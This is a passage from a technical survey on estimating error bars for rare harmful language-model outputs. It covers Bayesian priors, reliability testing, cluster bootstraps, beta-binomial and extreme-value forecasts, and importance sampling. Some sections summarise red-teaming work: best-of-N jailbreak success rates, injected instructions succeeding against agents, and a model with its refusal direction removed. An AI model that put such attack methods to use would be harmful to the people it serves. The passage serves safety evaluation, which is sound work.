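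The reason is that Rubin's method in effect gives zero prior probability to any value absent from the sample, as Aitkin (2008) explains in *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference*. *A nonparametric Bayesian analysis of heterogeneous treatment effects in digital experimentation* (2014) shows that, in the limit as the prior weight on each possible value goes to zero, the posterior weight of every unobserved value becomes exactly zero. Rubin doubted that it was reasonable to assume that all possible values had already appeared. For hits and misses, this assumption is wrong whenever k = 0, because the analyst knows that a completion could be a hit.

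Aitkin found the assumption fairly harmless for estimating average income. In 1,000 samples of 40 family incomes, the Bayesian bootstrap's 95% interval contained the true average 92.7% of the time, against 93.3% for the percentile bootstrap. Giving some prior weight to unobserved incomes made the coverage slightly worse. Carota (2009), in *Beyond Objective Priors for the Bayesian Bootstrap Analysis of Survey Data*, attributes this to Aitkin spreading the weight evenly across a range in which real incomes are unevenly distributed. An average income hardly depends on any one missing value, but the estimated probability of a rare event after no hits depends entirely on the missing value 1, which represents a hit.

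*Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping* (2026) describes a version of the Bayesian bootstrap with a proper prior, which can reserve some probability for values that have not appeared. For yes-or-no data, this is again a Beta(a, b) prior with positive a. The paper also proves that Efron's bootstrap, Rubin's bootstrap and this version agree to first order as the sample grows while the prior stays fixed. For rare events, however, even a sample of a million is too small to rely on this agreement if it contains no hits.

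### Coverage in small evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested Bayesian and bootstrap intervals on simulated language model evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution and generated 200 data sets for each one at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. For each data set, they computed intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, using a uniform prior for the Bayesian interval and 10,000 resamples for the bootstrap. They then checked how often the intervals contained the true accuracy.

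The Bayesian and Wilson intervals had close to the stated coverage at every sample size. The textbook and bootstrap intervals had much lower coverage than stated in small samples, and even with 100 questions the textbook 95% interval covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for evaluations of this kind over the exact interval, which was wider than necessary. They also prefer Bayesian methods for more complicated data, such as several questions about one passage of text, where good non-Bayesian intervals are harder to find.

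The Bayesian intervals had good average coverage because the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the analysis used as its prior. When the two distributions match, average coverage equals the stated level at any sample size. Bowyer and colleagues also tested mismatched priors by simulating models that tend to do well or badly, and the Bayesian intervals generally still covered the true accuracy at least as often as the textbook ones.

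These settings are far from rare events. A uniform distribution yields an accuracy below 0.001 about once in a thousand draws, and one below 10⁻⁶ about once in a million. If p were 10⁻⁶, 99.99% of data sets with 100 questions would contain no hits. For those data sets, the 95% interval would run from 0.00025 to 0.036, so its lower end would be 250 times the true probability. An interval can therefore have 95% coverage on average but almost no coverage for rare events.

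The lower end is above zero because the interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior on each side. An analyst with no hits can avoid this by reporting only an upper limit, or by using a highest-density interval, which contains the most probable values and so begins at zero. Bowyer and colleagues also tried highest-density intervals.

### What a credible limit means

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, find a credible limit more natural than a confidence limit because p has a 95% probability of being below a 95% credible limit. The limit's coverage, which is how often it would lie above the true p in repeated samples, can differ from 95% and varies widely among the priors above.

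The 95% upper limit from a uniform prior is almost identical to the exact one-sided limit, so its coverage is at least about 95% for every small p. Under the Jeffreys prior, the limit after no hits is 1.9/n. If the true p is slightly higher, every test without a hit gives a limit that is too low, and coverage drops to 85%.

For Beta(0.01, 1), the limit after no hits is too low whenever np is above 0.0034. From there until np reaches about 3, its coverage is the probability of at least one hit, 1 − exp(−np), which is also the ceiling on the ordinary bootstrap's coverage. The Bayesian calculation is correct. If a developer tested many behaviours whose probabilities followed Beta(0.01, 1), 95% of the limits would be correct, mostly because the true probabilities would be extremely small. The developer's safety claim is therefore no stronger than the evidence that the behaviours' probabilities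 follow this distribution.

### Claims from failure-free testing

Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, proposed Bayesian formulas that combine the results of random software tests with prior assumptions about the failure probability. The formulas also include the distribution of inputs, so engineers can adjust the estimate if they revise their assumptions about how the software will be used. With a beta(a, b) prior, the posterior mean after n tests without failure is a/(a + b + n), which is never zero. With a uniform prior, it is 1/(n + 2), or about 1/n when n is large.

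Littlewood and Strigini did not dispute such formulas, but they showed how little a failure-free test can support by itself. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant, unknown rate, and gave that rate a gamma prior, the counterpart of a beta prior for rates. After a period t₀ without failures, the probability of surviving a further period t is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

With a flat prior (a = 1, b = 0), the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only even odds of surviving another thousand. One requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour. Even odds of surviving 10⁹ hours would require 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

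After a million completions without a hit, a uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the next million will also contain none. If the test prompts match real use, the same prior gives a 0.04% chance of a whole day without a hit at the ChatGPT traffic that Chatterji and colleagues reported. A Beta(0.01, 1) prior gives a 92% chance.

A strong prior can let an engineer claim more than a test covers. Littlewood and Strigini asked what prior belief would lead an observer to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the software had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. A prior with a = 0.11 and b = 837 gives that result, but it puts the chance at 46% before any testing. A prior with a = 0.5 that gives the same result starts at almost 50%. The test therefore adds very little, and an observer who reaches this conclusion must have largely believed it beforehand.

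They concluded that nobody could then demonstrate ultra-high reliability for complex software, even if a developer achieved it. One alternative is to design the surrounding system so that it does not need such reliable software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Language models are easier to test in that many copies can generate completions in parallel, and a billion completions are more practical than a billion hours of operation. But the strength of the claim still depends on the length of the test in the same way.

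**Testing again after a fix.** Littlewood and Wright considered a nuclear reactor shutdown system that had to be shown, with 99% confidence, to have a failure probability below 10⁻³. With a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. The standard confidence calculation gives 4,603, one more, because the prior counts as one extra demand without a failure. If a failure does occur, engineers repair the fault and test again, and the obvious rule is to require another 4,602 demands without a failure.

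That rule ignores the failure in the first test. It also rewards repeated testing, since a system with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻³ passes 1% of such tests and will eventually pass if its owners keep retesting it. Littlewood and Wright instead count the failure against the repaired system. One failure raises the total requirement to 6,635 demands, and two raise it to 8,402. The repaired system therefore needs 5,635 further successes if the first failure came on demand 1,000, more than the original test required, but only 2,033 if it came on demand 4,602.

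A developer who finds a harmful completion, retrains the model and repeats the test may also be tempted to restart the count from zero. Keeping the old hit in the count is cautious if the retraining helped or had no effect. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their rule does not account for a repair that introduces a new and worse fault, which retraining could do.

### Priors from earlier models

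If a test is too short to support a strong claim, the remaining support must come from other evidence, such as data on earlier versions of the model or on similar behaviours of the same model. Engineers have long used related data in this way for hardware. A report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used simulations to compare ways of estimating a beta prior from the recorded failures of other components.

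Suppose an earlier model produced 30 hits in 30 million completions. A developer who expects the new version to behave the same way could use Beta(30, 30 million) as its prior. After a test of 10,000 completions without a hit, the 95% upper limit would be 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, over 200 times lower than with a uniform prior. If the two models really are alike, ignoring the earlier data would waste useful information.

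If the old and new models are not alike, the prior can hide the difference. Five hits in the 10,000 new completions would suggest a p of about 5 × 10⁻⁴, but the posterior mean would still be only 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The developer could guard against this with a prior that gives 90% of its weight to a distribution based on the old data and 10% to a uniform distribution. The uniform part would hold 18% of the posterior probability after two hits and 98% after three. But this safeguard only works if there are hits, and if the new model had a p of 10⁻⁵, ten times the old value, 90% of tests this size would contain none. A hierarchical prior estimates from the data how much models or prompts differ, which makes the weighting less arbitrary, but it needs data from several models or prompts.

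Bowyer and colleagues avoid informative priors for a related reason. Such priors can tighten error bars, but they work best when the true prior distribution is known, and that knowledge is usually unavailable or unreliable.

Littlewood and Strigini separate two sources of error in predicting a new product's success from past products. The record of past products is usually short, and the new product may not belong to the same population. They had no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software were, or to decide how a difference should change one's expectations. If the products are comparable and the development method's success rate has a uniform prior, n successes out of n give the next product a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe products, this probability is 6/7, so the sixth has about a 14% chance of being unsafe.

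*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where thorough safety assessments turned out to be badly wrong. A new language model may differ from its predecessor in training data, size and safety training all at once. If it does, the old model's hit rate is weak evidence about the new model's, however many completions it came from.

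### Conservative Bayesian inference

People can often defend a rough prior belief, such as 90% confidence that p is below some value, but not the detailed shape of a beta distribution. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) assume that safety claims will inevitably be uncertain and will continue to rely partly on expert judgement. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the expert state only the beliefs that evidence supports, then finds the least favourable result among all priors consistent with those beliefs.

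Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve this problem for software tests with independent results. The assessor divides the possible values of p into ranges and gives each range a probability. Among the priors that fit these probabilities, Salako and Muhammad find the one that gives the lowest probability of no failures in the next m uses. With no failures so far, this prior puts all of each range's probability on a single value.

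Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that p is at most 10⁻⁶ and has no view on how the other 10% is distributed. Before any testing, the worst case puts that 10% on p = 1, so the probability that the next completion is a hit could be as high as 10%. A test of 10,000 completions without a hit rules out large values of p, and very small values contribute little risk, so the worst case then puts the 10% at about 1.05 × 10⁻⁴, where a test of this size has about a 35% chance of finding no hits. It puts the 90% at 10⁻⁶, the top of its range.

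In this worst case, the probability that the next completion is a hit is 4.9 × 10⁻⁶. This is five times the value the assessor had 90% confidence in, but only a twentieth of the estimate from a uniform prior. A modest test can therefore remove the worst doubts about a strong belief, though it could never establish the belief by itself.

Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. If the assessor asks about the next million completions, the worst-case position of the 10% moves to about 5.7 × 10⁻⁶, and the probability of no hits in that million is at least 33%. A prior that gives a conservative estimate for the next completion may therefore give an overly optimistic one for a day's traffic. As the assessor adds ranges, the answer approaches the one given by a fully specified prior.

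The result still depends on the original 90%. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) applies the method to beliefs about how a new system compares with an older one, such as the claim that it is at least as safe. This suits a developer with data on an earlier model, who may be able to justify claiming that the new model is probably no worse, but not that it is the same.

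*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when an assessor doubts that tests are independent, additional tests without failure can eventually reduce the assessor's conservative confidence that the failure probability p is below a limit. If all the results are copies of the first one, a system passes any number of tests with probability 1 − p. A long run of successes is then more probable for a bad system with copied results than for a fairly good one with independent results. The worst-case prior in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) combines acceptable values of p with the kind of dependence that makes a run of tests without failure unlikely, and unacceptable values with the kind that makes it likely.

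The decline does not occur if the assessor gives some prior probability to p being exactly zero, which may be reasonable for a simple program that could be free of faults. Such a prior is rarely justified for a language model sampled at an ordinary temperature. The model's test results can also easily be dependent, for instance when the experimenter draws thousands of completions from each of a few prompts.

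## When a few prompts produce most of the hits

A developer who draws 1,000 completions from each of 1,000 prompts has a million completions, but they are not independent, because completions from the same prompt share a hit rate. One prompt with a 10% hit rate adds about 100 hits to the total, and a developer who happened not to pick that prompt would miss all of them. An error bar for an average over prompts has to account for the choice of prompts as well as the random sampling of completions.

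### The design effect

Suppose the developer picks M prompts at random from some distribution and draws r completions from each, so that n = Mr. Let pᵢ be the hit rate of prompt i, and p the average of pᵢ over the distribution. Completions of different prompts are independent. Two completions of the same prompt have a covariance equal to the variance of pᵢ, because both are likelier to be hits when pᵢ is high. Adding up the variances and covariances gives

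variance of k/n = (p(1 − p)/n) × [1 + (r − 1)ρ], where ρ = Var(pᵢ) / (p(1 − p))

The ratio ρ is the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if all prompts have the same hit rate, and 1 if every prompt produces either only hits or only misses. Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent completions that would give the same precision.

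Suppose that one of the 1,000 prompts yields 99 hits and the other 999 yield one hit between them. The overall hit rate is 10⁻⁴. Treating the completions as independent gives a relative standard error of 10%, the usual figure for 100 hits. But ρ is about 0.1 here, so the design effect is about 1 + 999 × 0.1, or roughly 100. The million completions are therefore equivalent to about 10,000 independent ones, which would yield one hit on average, so the relative standard error is about 100%. The 99 hits measure only how dangerous that one prompt is.

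Spreading the same number of completions over more prompts greatly reduces the design effect. With the same ρ, it would be about 1.9 for 100,000 prompts with ten completions each, and 1 for a million prompts with one each. However, a single completion per prompt gives no information about how hit rates differ between prompts.

### Resampling completions, prompts or both

Resampling completions within each prompt keeps the list of prompts fixed. This is the right choice if the estimate is about that specific list, such as a standard set of attack prompts that a developer runs on every new model. The cluster bootstrap resamples prompts and keeps all the completions of each prompt it draws. It estimates how much the hit rate would vary across new sets of prompts from the same source, which is usually what a developer needs to know before a release. A hierarchical bootstrap resamples prompts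 and then resamples the completions within each one. The table applies all three methods to the example.

| What the analyst resamples | 95% percentile interval for p | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Completions within each prompt | 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | How much would the hit rate change if we reran these 1,000 prompts? |
| Prompts | 0 to 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | How much would it change with 1,000 new prompts? |
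| Prompts, then completions | 0 to 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | The same, with some extra allowance for chance in the completions |

With one dangerous prompt in the sample, the cluster bootstrap gives much the same interval as the ordinary bootstrap does with one hit, and the upper end is again too low. The exact upper limit on the share of dangerous prompts is 5.6 in 1,000. If they all had a hit rate near 10%, p would be about 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ at that limit.

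*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents that operate computers, warns that resampling only individual runs greatly understates the uncertainty, because it leaves out differences in difficulty between scenarios. The paper proposes a hierarchical bootstrap that resamples scenarios, then environment settings, then runs.

As Anglin notes, the hierarchical bootstrap is more conservative than the cluster bootstrap. Its intervals are wider partly because it counts the randomness in the completions twice. That randomness accounts for some of the variation in observed hit counts between prompts, so resampling the prompts already includes it, and resampling the completions adds it again. If all prompts had the same hit rate and many completions each, the hierarchical bootstrap would double the variance and make the interval about 41% too wide. In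 the example, the differences between prompts are so large that double counting hardly widens the interval.

### Dangerous prompts that the sample missed

A resample of M prompts omits any given prompt with probability (1 − 1/M)ᴹ, which is about 37% for large M. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise reports that each resample of recorded agent runs contains roughly 63% of the distinct runs. In the example, more than a third of the resamples lack the one prompt that produced nearly all the hits.

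These omissions at least widen the interval. A worse problem is that no resample can contain a dangerous prompt that was missing from the original sample. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, about 90% of samples of 1,000 prompts include none. For those samples, the bootstrap gives an interval at or near zero.

*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) measured how much more often injected instructions succeed against an AI agent with a long history than against one with a fresh start. It resampled the attack targets 2,000 times, keeping all the results for each target together. For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the difference was 35.1 percentage points, with an interval from 30.6 to 39.5. No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in either condition, so every resample gave a difference of zero. The paper sensibly labels that interval degenerate and treats the result as a negative control.

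After a test with no hits, an analyst can still get a guaranteed upper limit by counting prompts instead of completions. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen prompt yields at least one hit in r completions. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on q is about 3/M. A prompt is at least as likely to produce a hit in r completions as in one, so p cannot be larger than q. With 1,000 prompts, the upper limit on p is about 3 × 10⁻³, whether each prompt gets one completion or a thousand. With a thousand completions per prompt, treating all million as independent would give 3 × 10⁻⁶. The higher limit allows for the possibility that 0.3% of prompts produce a hit every time.

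Any limit between these two depends on an assumption about how hit rates vary. Anglin's version of the cluster bootstrap, for example, adds an invented cluster to the data before resampling. With 1,000 prompts and no hits, the upper end would be 3 × 10⁻⁶ if the invented prompt had one hit in 1,000 completions, and 3 × 10⁻³ if all its completions were hits.

### A shared distribution of hit rates

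A hierarchical Bayesian model makes the assumption explicit by treating the hit rates as draws from a shared distribution, whose shape the analyst estimates from all the prompts together. With a beta distribution, the model is

pᵢ ~ Beta(a, b)

kᵢ ~ Binomial(r, pᵢ)

where kᵢ is the number of hits from prompt i. Averaging over the unknown pᵢ gives the beta-binomial distribution of the hit count:

P(kᵢ = j) = C(r, j) × B(j + a, r − j + b) / B(a, b)

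Here C(r, j) is the number of ways to choose j completions out of r, and B is the beta function. The analyst multiplies these probabilities over all prompts and finds the a and b that make the data most probable. A fully Bayesian analysis gives a and b their own priors and computes a posterior for them, so its error bars include uncertainty about the shared distribution. The intraclass correlation in this model is 1/(a + b + 1).

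Once a and b are known, the beta-binomial update gives each prompt an estimated rate of (a + kᵢ)/(a + b + r). Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 99.9, so the average hit rate is 0.1%. A prompt with five hits in 100 completions then has an estimate of about 2.6% instead of 5%, and a prompt with none has 0.05% instead of zero. This method, called partial pooling, moves noisy estimates towards the average, and moves them less when a prompt has more completions.

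The model can also predict hit rates for untested prompts, which the cluster bootstrap cannot do. Under Beta(0.1, 99.9), about one new prompt in three million has a hit rate above 10%. But that figure comes from the beta formula, and no feasible test could check it directly.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models to AI evaluations. Their models assume that the logit of the success rate, log(p/(1 − p)), is normally distributed across groups, rather than that the rate itself has a beta distribution. They recommend pooling especially for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. The simple average over all questions is close to the reasoning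 accuracy because there are more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two accuracies, with an interval wide enough to reflect the difference between them.

Priors that suit accuracies may be badly wrong for rare events. The prior in that example centres the overall logit on 0 (a success rate of 50%), with a standard deviation of about 1. A rate of 10⁻⁶ has a logit of −13.8, so an analyst who reused this prior for a rare output would start out almost certain that the output was common.

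*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found that results from repeated runs of a mathematics test and an agent test varied more than binomial sampling predicts, so a beta-binomial extension fitted them markedly better. Standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty, but the ranking of the agents barely changed.

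These gains hold when most groups have some successes. When no prompt has produced a hit, the data cannot determine a and b, and the posterior depends on their priors much as it did for a single prompt. A single beta distribution also cannot represent two distinct groups of prompts, such as when one prompt in 10,000 has a hit rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of 10⁻⁹. If the sample contains only prompts from the safe group, pooling makes their estimates steadier but provides no information about the dangerous ones.

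### Repeated attempts and the lower tail

The average p depends mostly on the prompts with the highest hit rates. A developer who worries about persistent attackers needs a different quantity, the share of prompts that yield at least one hit in N attempts. For large N, that share depends on the lower tail of the distribution, because only prompts with very low rates still have no hits. Under the beta model,

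share of prompts with a hit in N attempts ≈ 1 − (Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)) × N⁻ᵃ

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved a more general version. Under mild conditions, the share of prompts without a hit falls as N⁻ᵃ if and only if the density of hit rates near zero is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹. The chance of no hits falls exponentially for each prompt taken alone, but a supply of ever more resistant prompts turns the average into a power law.

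A small test can hardly distinguish lower tails that lead to very different results. The table compares two beta distributions with the same average hit rate.

| | Beta(0.1, 99.9) | Beta(1, 999) |
|---|---|---|
| Average hit rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected prompts with a hit, out of 159 with 100 completions each | 11 | 14 |
| Share of prompts with a hit in 1,000 attempts | 21% | 50% |
| Share of prompts with no hit in a million attempts | 40% | 0.1% |

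In the small test, the difference between 11 and 14 prompts is about as large as the sampling error. But after a million attempts per prompt, 40% of prompts remain unbroken under one distribution and almost none under the other.

The beta model has predicted well over shorter ranges. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests and used the beta model to predict the share that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The average error across 12 combinations of attack, model and grader was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a baseline that used each request's own observed rate. The baseline's predictions tend to be too low because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated rate of zero, so it is predicted to fail however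 many more attempts are made.

This is an extrapolation by a factor of ten, and the true shares were all above 72%, so the method has not yet been tested on behaviour that is rare on nearly every prompt. The confidence interval that Feng and colleagues derive for their preferred estimator accounts only for uncertainty in the exponent a, and treats the success share at 100 attempts as exact and the beta model as correct.

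Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, improve the fit by choosing which prompts to sample. They always sample next from the prompt with the fewest hits, breaking ties by fewest attempts. This procedure suits predictions about many attempts but not estimates of the average p, which depends most on the prompts with high hit rates.

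Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted beta distribution may not match the true one. As they take more samples from the same prompts, their prediction converges to that of the best-fitting beta distribution, which can still be wrong. Their data contain 10,000 attempts per prompt, so they could not test the method on hit rates below about 10⁻⁴. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) builds on their approach with a separate statistical model that predicts an average rate for each question. It uses the beta distribution only for the remaining variation between questions.

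### Extrapolating to the worst prompt

Anthropic's method for forecasting rare behaviours extrapolates the upper tail instead. It estimates how high the hit rate of the worst prompt will be in a deployment with far more prompts than the test:

1. Measure the hit rate p of every test prompt. For one exact output, the model's token probabilities give p directly, so even a rate of 10⁻⁸ needs no hits.
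2. Convert each rate to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating ψ to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/N, where N is the number of prompts in deployment, and convert the score back to a rate.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the highest hit rate is 10⁻³ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁵. Their values of −log p are 6.9 and 11.5, so −log p is multiplied by 0.6 when the share of prompts shrinks tenfold. Extending a line through these two points by two more tenfold steps gives 6.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 2.5 for the worst prompt in 100,000, a hit rate of about 8%. If the highest rate in the test had been 3 × 10⁻³, the forecast would be 23%. Fitting ten points reduces the effect of any one prompt, but Anthropic notes that the forecasts still depend on chance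 in the test set.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard forms. Anthropic assumes the Gumbel form, whose tail is a straight line on this plot.

Anthropic tested the method with automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Each test used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by over three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a normal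 distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Anthropic simulated the total risk over 500,000 prompts by resampling its 100,000 prompts with replacement, and it acknowledges that this slightly underestimates the risk. Resampling cannot add the worse prompts that a larger set would contain. Anthropic gives no error bars for the forecasts and leaves them to future work.

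### When the tail is not a straight line

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, show that part of the error in such forecasts comes from fitting a line to a few ranked scores. This part makes the forecast too high on average for nearly any practical choice of sample sizes, which agrees with Anthropic's finding that most of its forecasts were too high. Another part comes from any bend in the tail, which can add to the overestimate or partly cancel it, depending on the bend's direction.

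The most dangerous error occurs when the test set misses a rare group of high-risk prompts that appears in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum simulated this case with an agent that crosses small grids, about 0.15% of which are full of traps. Test sets contained 0.15 such grids on average, so about 86% had none, while the deployment set contained about three. A line fitted only to the ordinary grids does not account for the risk from the trap-filled ones.

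Real data have no single tail shape either. Schwarzer and Niekum examined several scores, including answer length and toxicity, on WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. The shape varied greatly between scores and between sample sizes, so a good fit for one behaviour is weak evidence that the same line will work for another.

One proposed remedy is to train the model until its failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error for the worst prompt about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. The model was small, with 0.6 billion parameters, and the mixture of easy and hard attacks was artificial. The training also required known attacks, so it is unclear how much it would help with a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

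### Why the bootstrap fails for a maximum

Resampling the prompts and recording the highest hit rate each time does not reliably supply the missing error bars. The highest rate in a resample never exceeds the highest in the original sample. It equals that maximum about 63% of the time and the second-highest original rate about 23% of the time, and collecting more prompts barely changes these percentages.

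Bickel and Freedman (1981), in *Some Asymptotic Theory for the Bootstrap*, proved that the bootstrap works for a large class of statistics and gave counterexamples. The standard example of failure is the sample maximum. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) includes a short proof for numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown limit. As the sample grows, the gap between the sample maximum and the limit, multiplied by the sample size, approaches a smooth exponential distribution. The bootstrap version of this gap is exactly zero at least 63% of the time, so the two distributions stay different however large the sample is, and statisticians call the bootstrap inconsistent in this case.

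The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws resamples smaller than the dataset. If an analyst with 10,000 prompts draws only 500 at a time, the worst prompt appears in about 5% of resamples, instead of the 63% expected with full-size resamples. Swanepoel showed in 1986 the conditions under which this method gives the correct distribution of a maximum in large samples, according to *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018). The resample size has to grow with the data, but slowly enough that its share of the data shrinks towards zero.

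The analyst still has to convert the variation among samples of 500 into an error for 10,000. The error of an ordinary average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but *moonboot* (2024), which describes software for the method, points out that the error of the maximum of a uniform sample shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For hit rates, the conversion depends on the shape of the upper tail, which the analyst does not know. Drawing smaller samples also cannot show what the worst of a million prompts would be like.

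A Bayesian tail fit can estimate the uncertainty in the extrapolation. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the analyst could treat the nine scores above the tenth highest as draws from an exponential tail with an unknown scale. With a log-uniform prior on the scale, and an average excess that matches the line in the example, the 95% credible interval for the hit rate that one prompt in 100,000 exceeds runs from about 0.8% to 67%, compared with the point forecast of 8%. Allowing the tail to curve, with a prior on the curvature, would widen the interval further. Even the wider interval would cover only prompts from the same tail as those in the test, and an unseen group like the trap-filled grids could have hit rates far above it.

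### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), extrapolate between two models instead of across prompts. The models are Qwen 3 4B and a modified version without the internal direction associated with refusal. At each token, they mix the two models' logits, the scores that determine the token probabilities. A mixing weight α of 0 gives the modified model and 1 gives the original.

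For each harmful prompt, Pernice and Aranguri measure how often the mixture complies at several values of α, and plot the logarithm of that rate against α. They fit a straight line to the points where compliance is below 50% and extend it to α = 1. To find a starting point, they lower α from 0.95 in steps of 0.05, sampling ten completions at each step, until at least half comply. They then step back towards the original model, sampling up to 100 completions at each step, and stop when a step yields no hits.

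The 30-fold reduction in completions is for ranking prompts. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts with no hits in 100 completions of the original model, and tested how well their method separated those with at least one hit in 100,000 completions from those with none. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with a hit gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen prompt without one. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer completions than direct sampling to reach the same AUROC. But AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, and would be the same if every predicted rate were ten times too low, so the result does not show that estimating p takes 30 times fewer completions.

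The extrapolation also magnifies errors in the fitted points. Suppose compliance is 50% at α = 0.5 and the last measured point is one hit in 100 at α = 0.8. A line through these points predicts a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁴ for the original model. If the true rate at α = 0.8 were 0.3%, which one hit in 100 does not rule out, the prediction would be 10⁻⁴. The stopping rule adds an upward bias, because a step with a low rate enters the fit only if it happens to produce a hit.

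Resampling the completions at each α would show how much the fitted line varies by chance, but not whether a straight line is the right fit. Pernice and Aranguri say that the straight-line pattern is an empirical finding and may break down in other settings, and every resampled forecast depends on it. However many completions the developer draws, the forecast will be too high if the true curve bends downwards between the last measured point and α = 1, and too low if it bends upwards.

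## Error bars for importance-weighted samples

Pernice and Aranguri had to assume that hit rates follow a straight line between a modified model and the original. Importance sampling also draws completions from a modified model, but it doesn't need this assumption because it corrects for the difference using the exact token probabilities of both models. A thousand samples can be enough to estimate a probability of one in a million. The error bars are reliable only if the modified model produces every important kind of hit often enough, and this cannot be checked from the samples alone.

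### Weights and effective sample size

Let P(x) be the probability of completion x under the original model, and Q(x) its probability under the distribution that the experimenter samples from. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) leaves the event probability unchanged:

p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x)

The ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is the weight of completion x. The right-hand side is the average of w(x)f(x) over samples from Q, so the experimenter draws n completions from Q and computes

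p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)

A hit that is a thousand times likelier under Q than under P therefore counts as a thousandth of a hit. The estimate is unbiased as long as Q gives every possible hit a positive probability. Its variance is

Var(p̂) = (E[w²f] − p²) / n

where the expectation is over samples from Q. The variance would be zero if Q produced only hits, in the same proportions as the original model, because every weight would then equal p. Sampling from this ideal distribution is rarely feasible, but a cruder one can still help enormously. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ and half the draws from Q are hits, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. A thousand draws then give a relative standard error of about 3%, for which direct sampling would need a billion completions.

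Unequal weights reduce the precision. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of equally weighted hits that would give the same precision. With both sums taken over the hits,

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

relative standard error ≈ √(1/ESS − 1/n)

In direct sampling, every weight is 1, so the ESS is k and the relative standard error is about 1/√k, as before. But if 999 hits have equal weights and one more hit has 1,000 times that weight, the ESS is only about 4, because that one hit supplies half of the estimate.

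### Resampling hits with their weights

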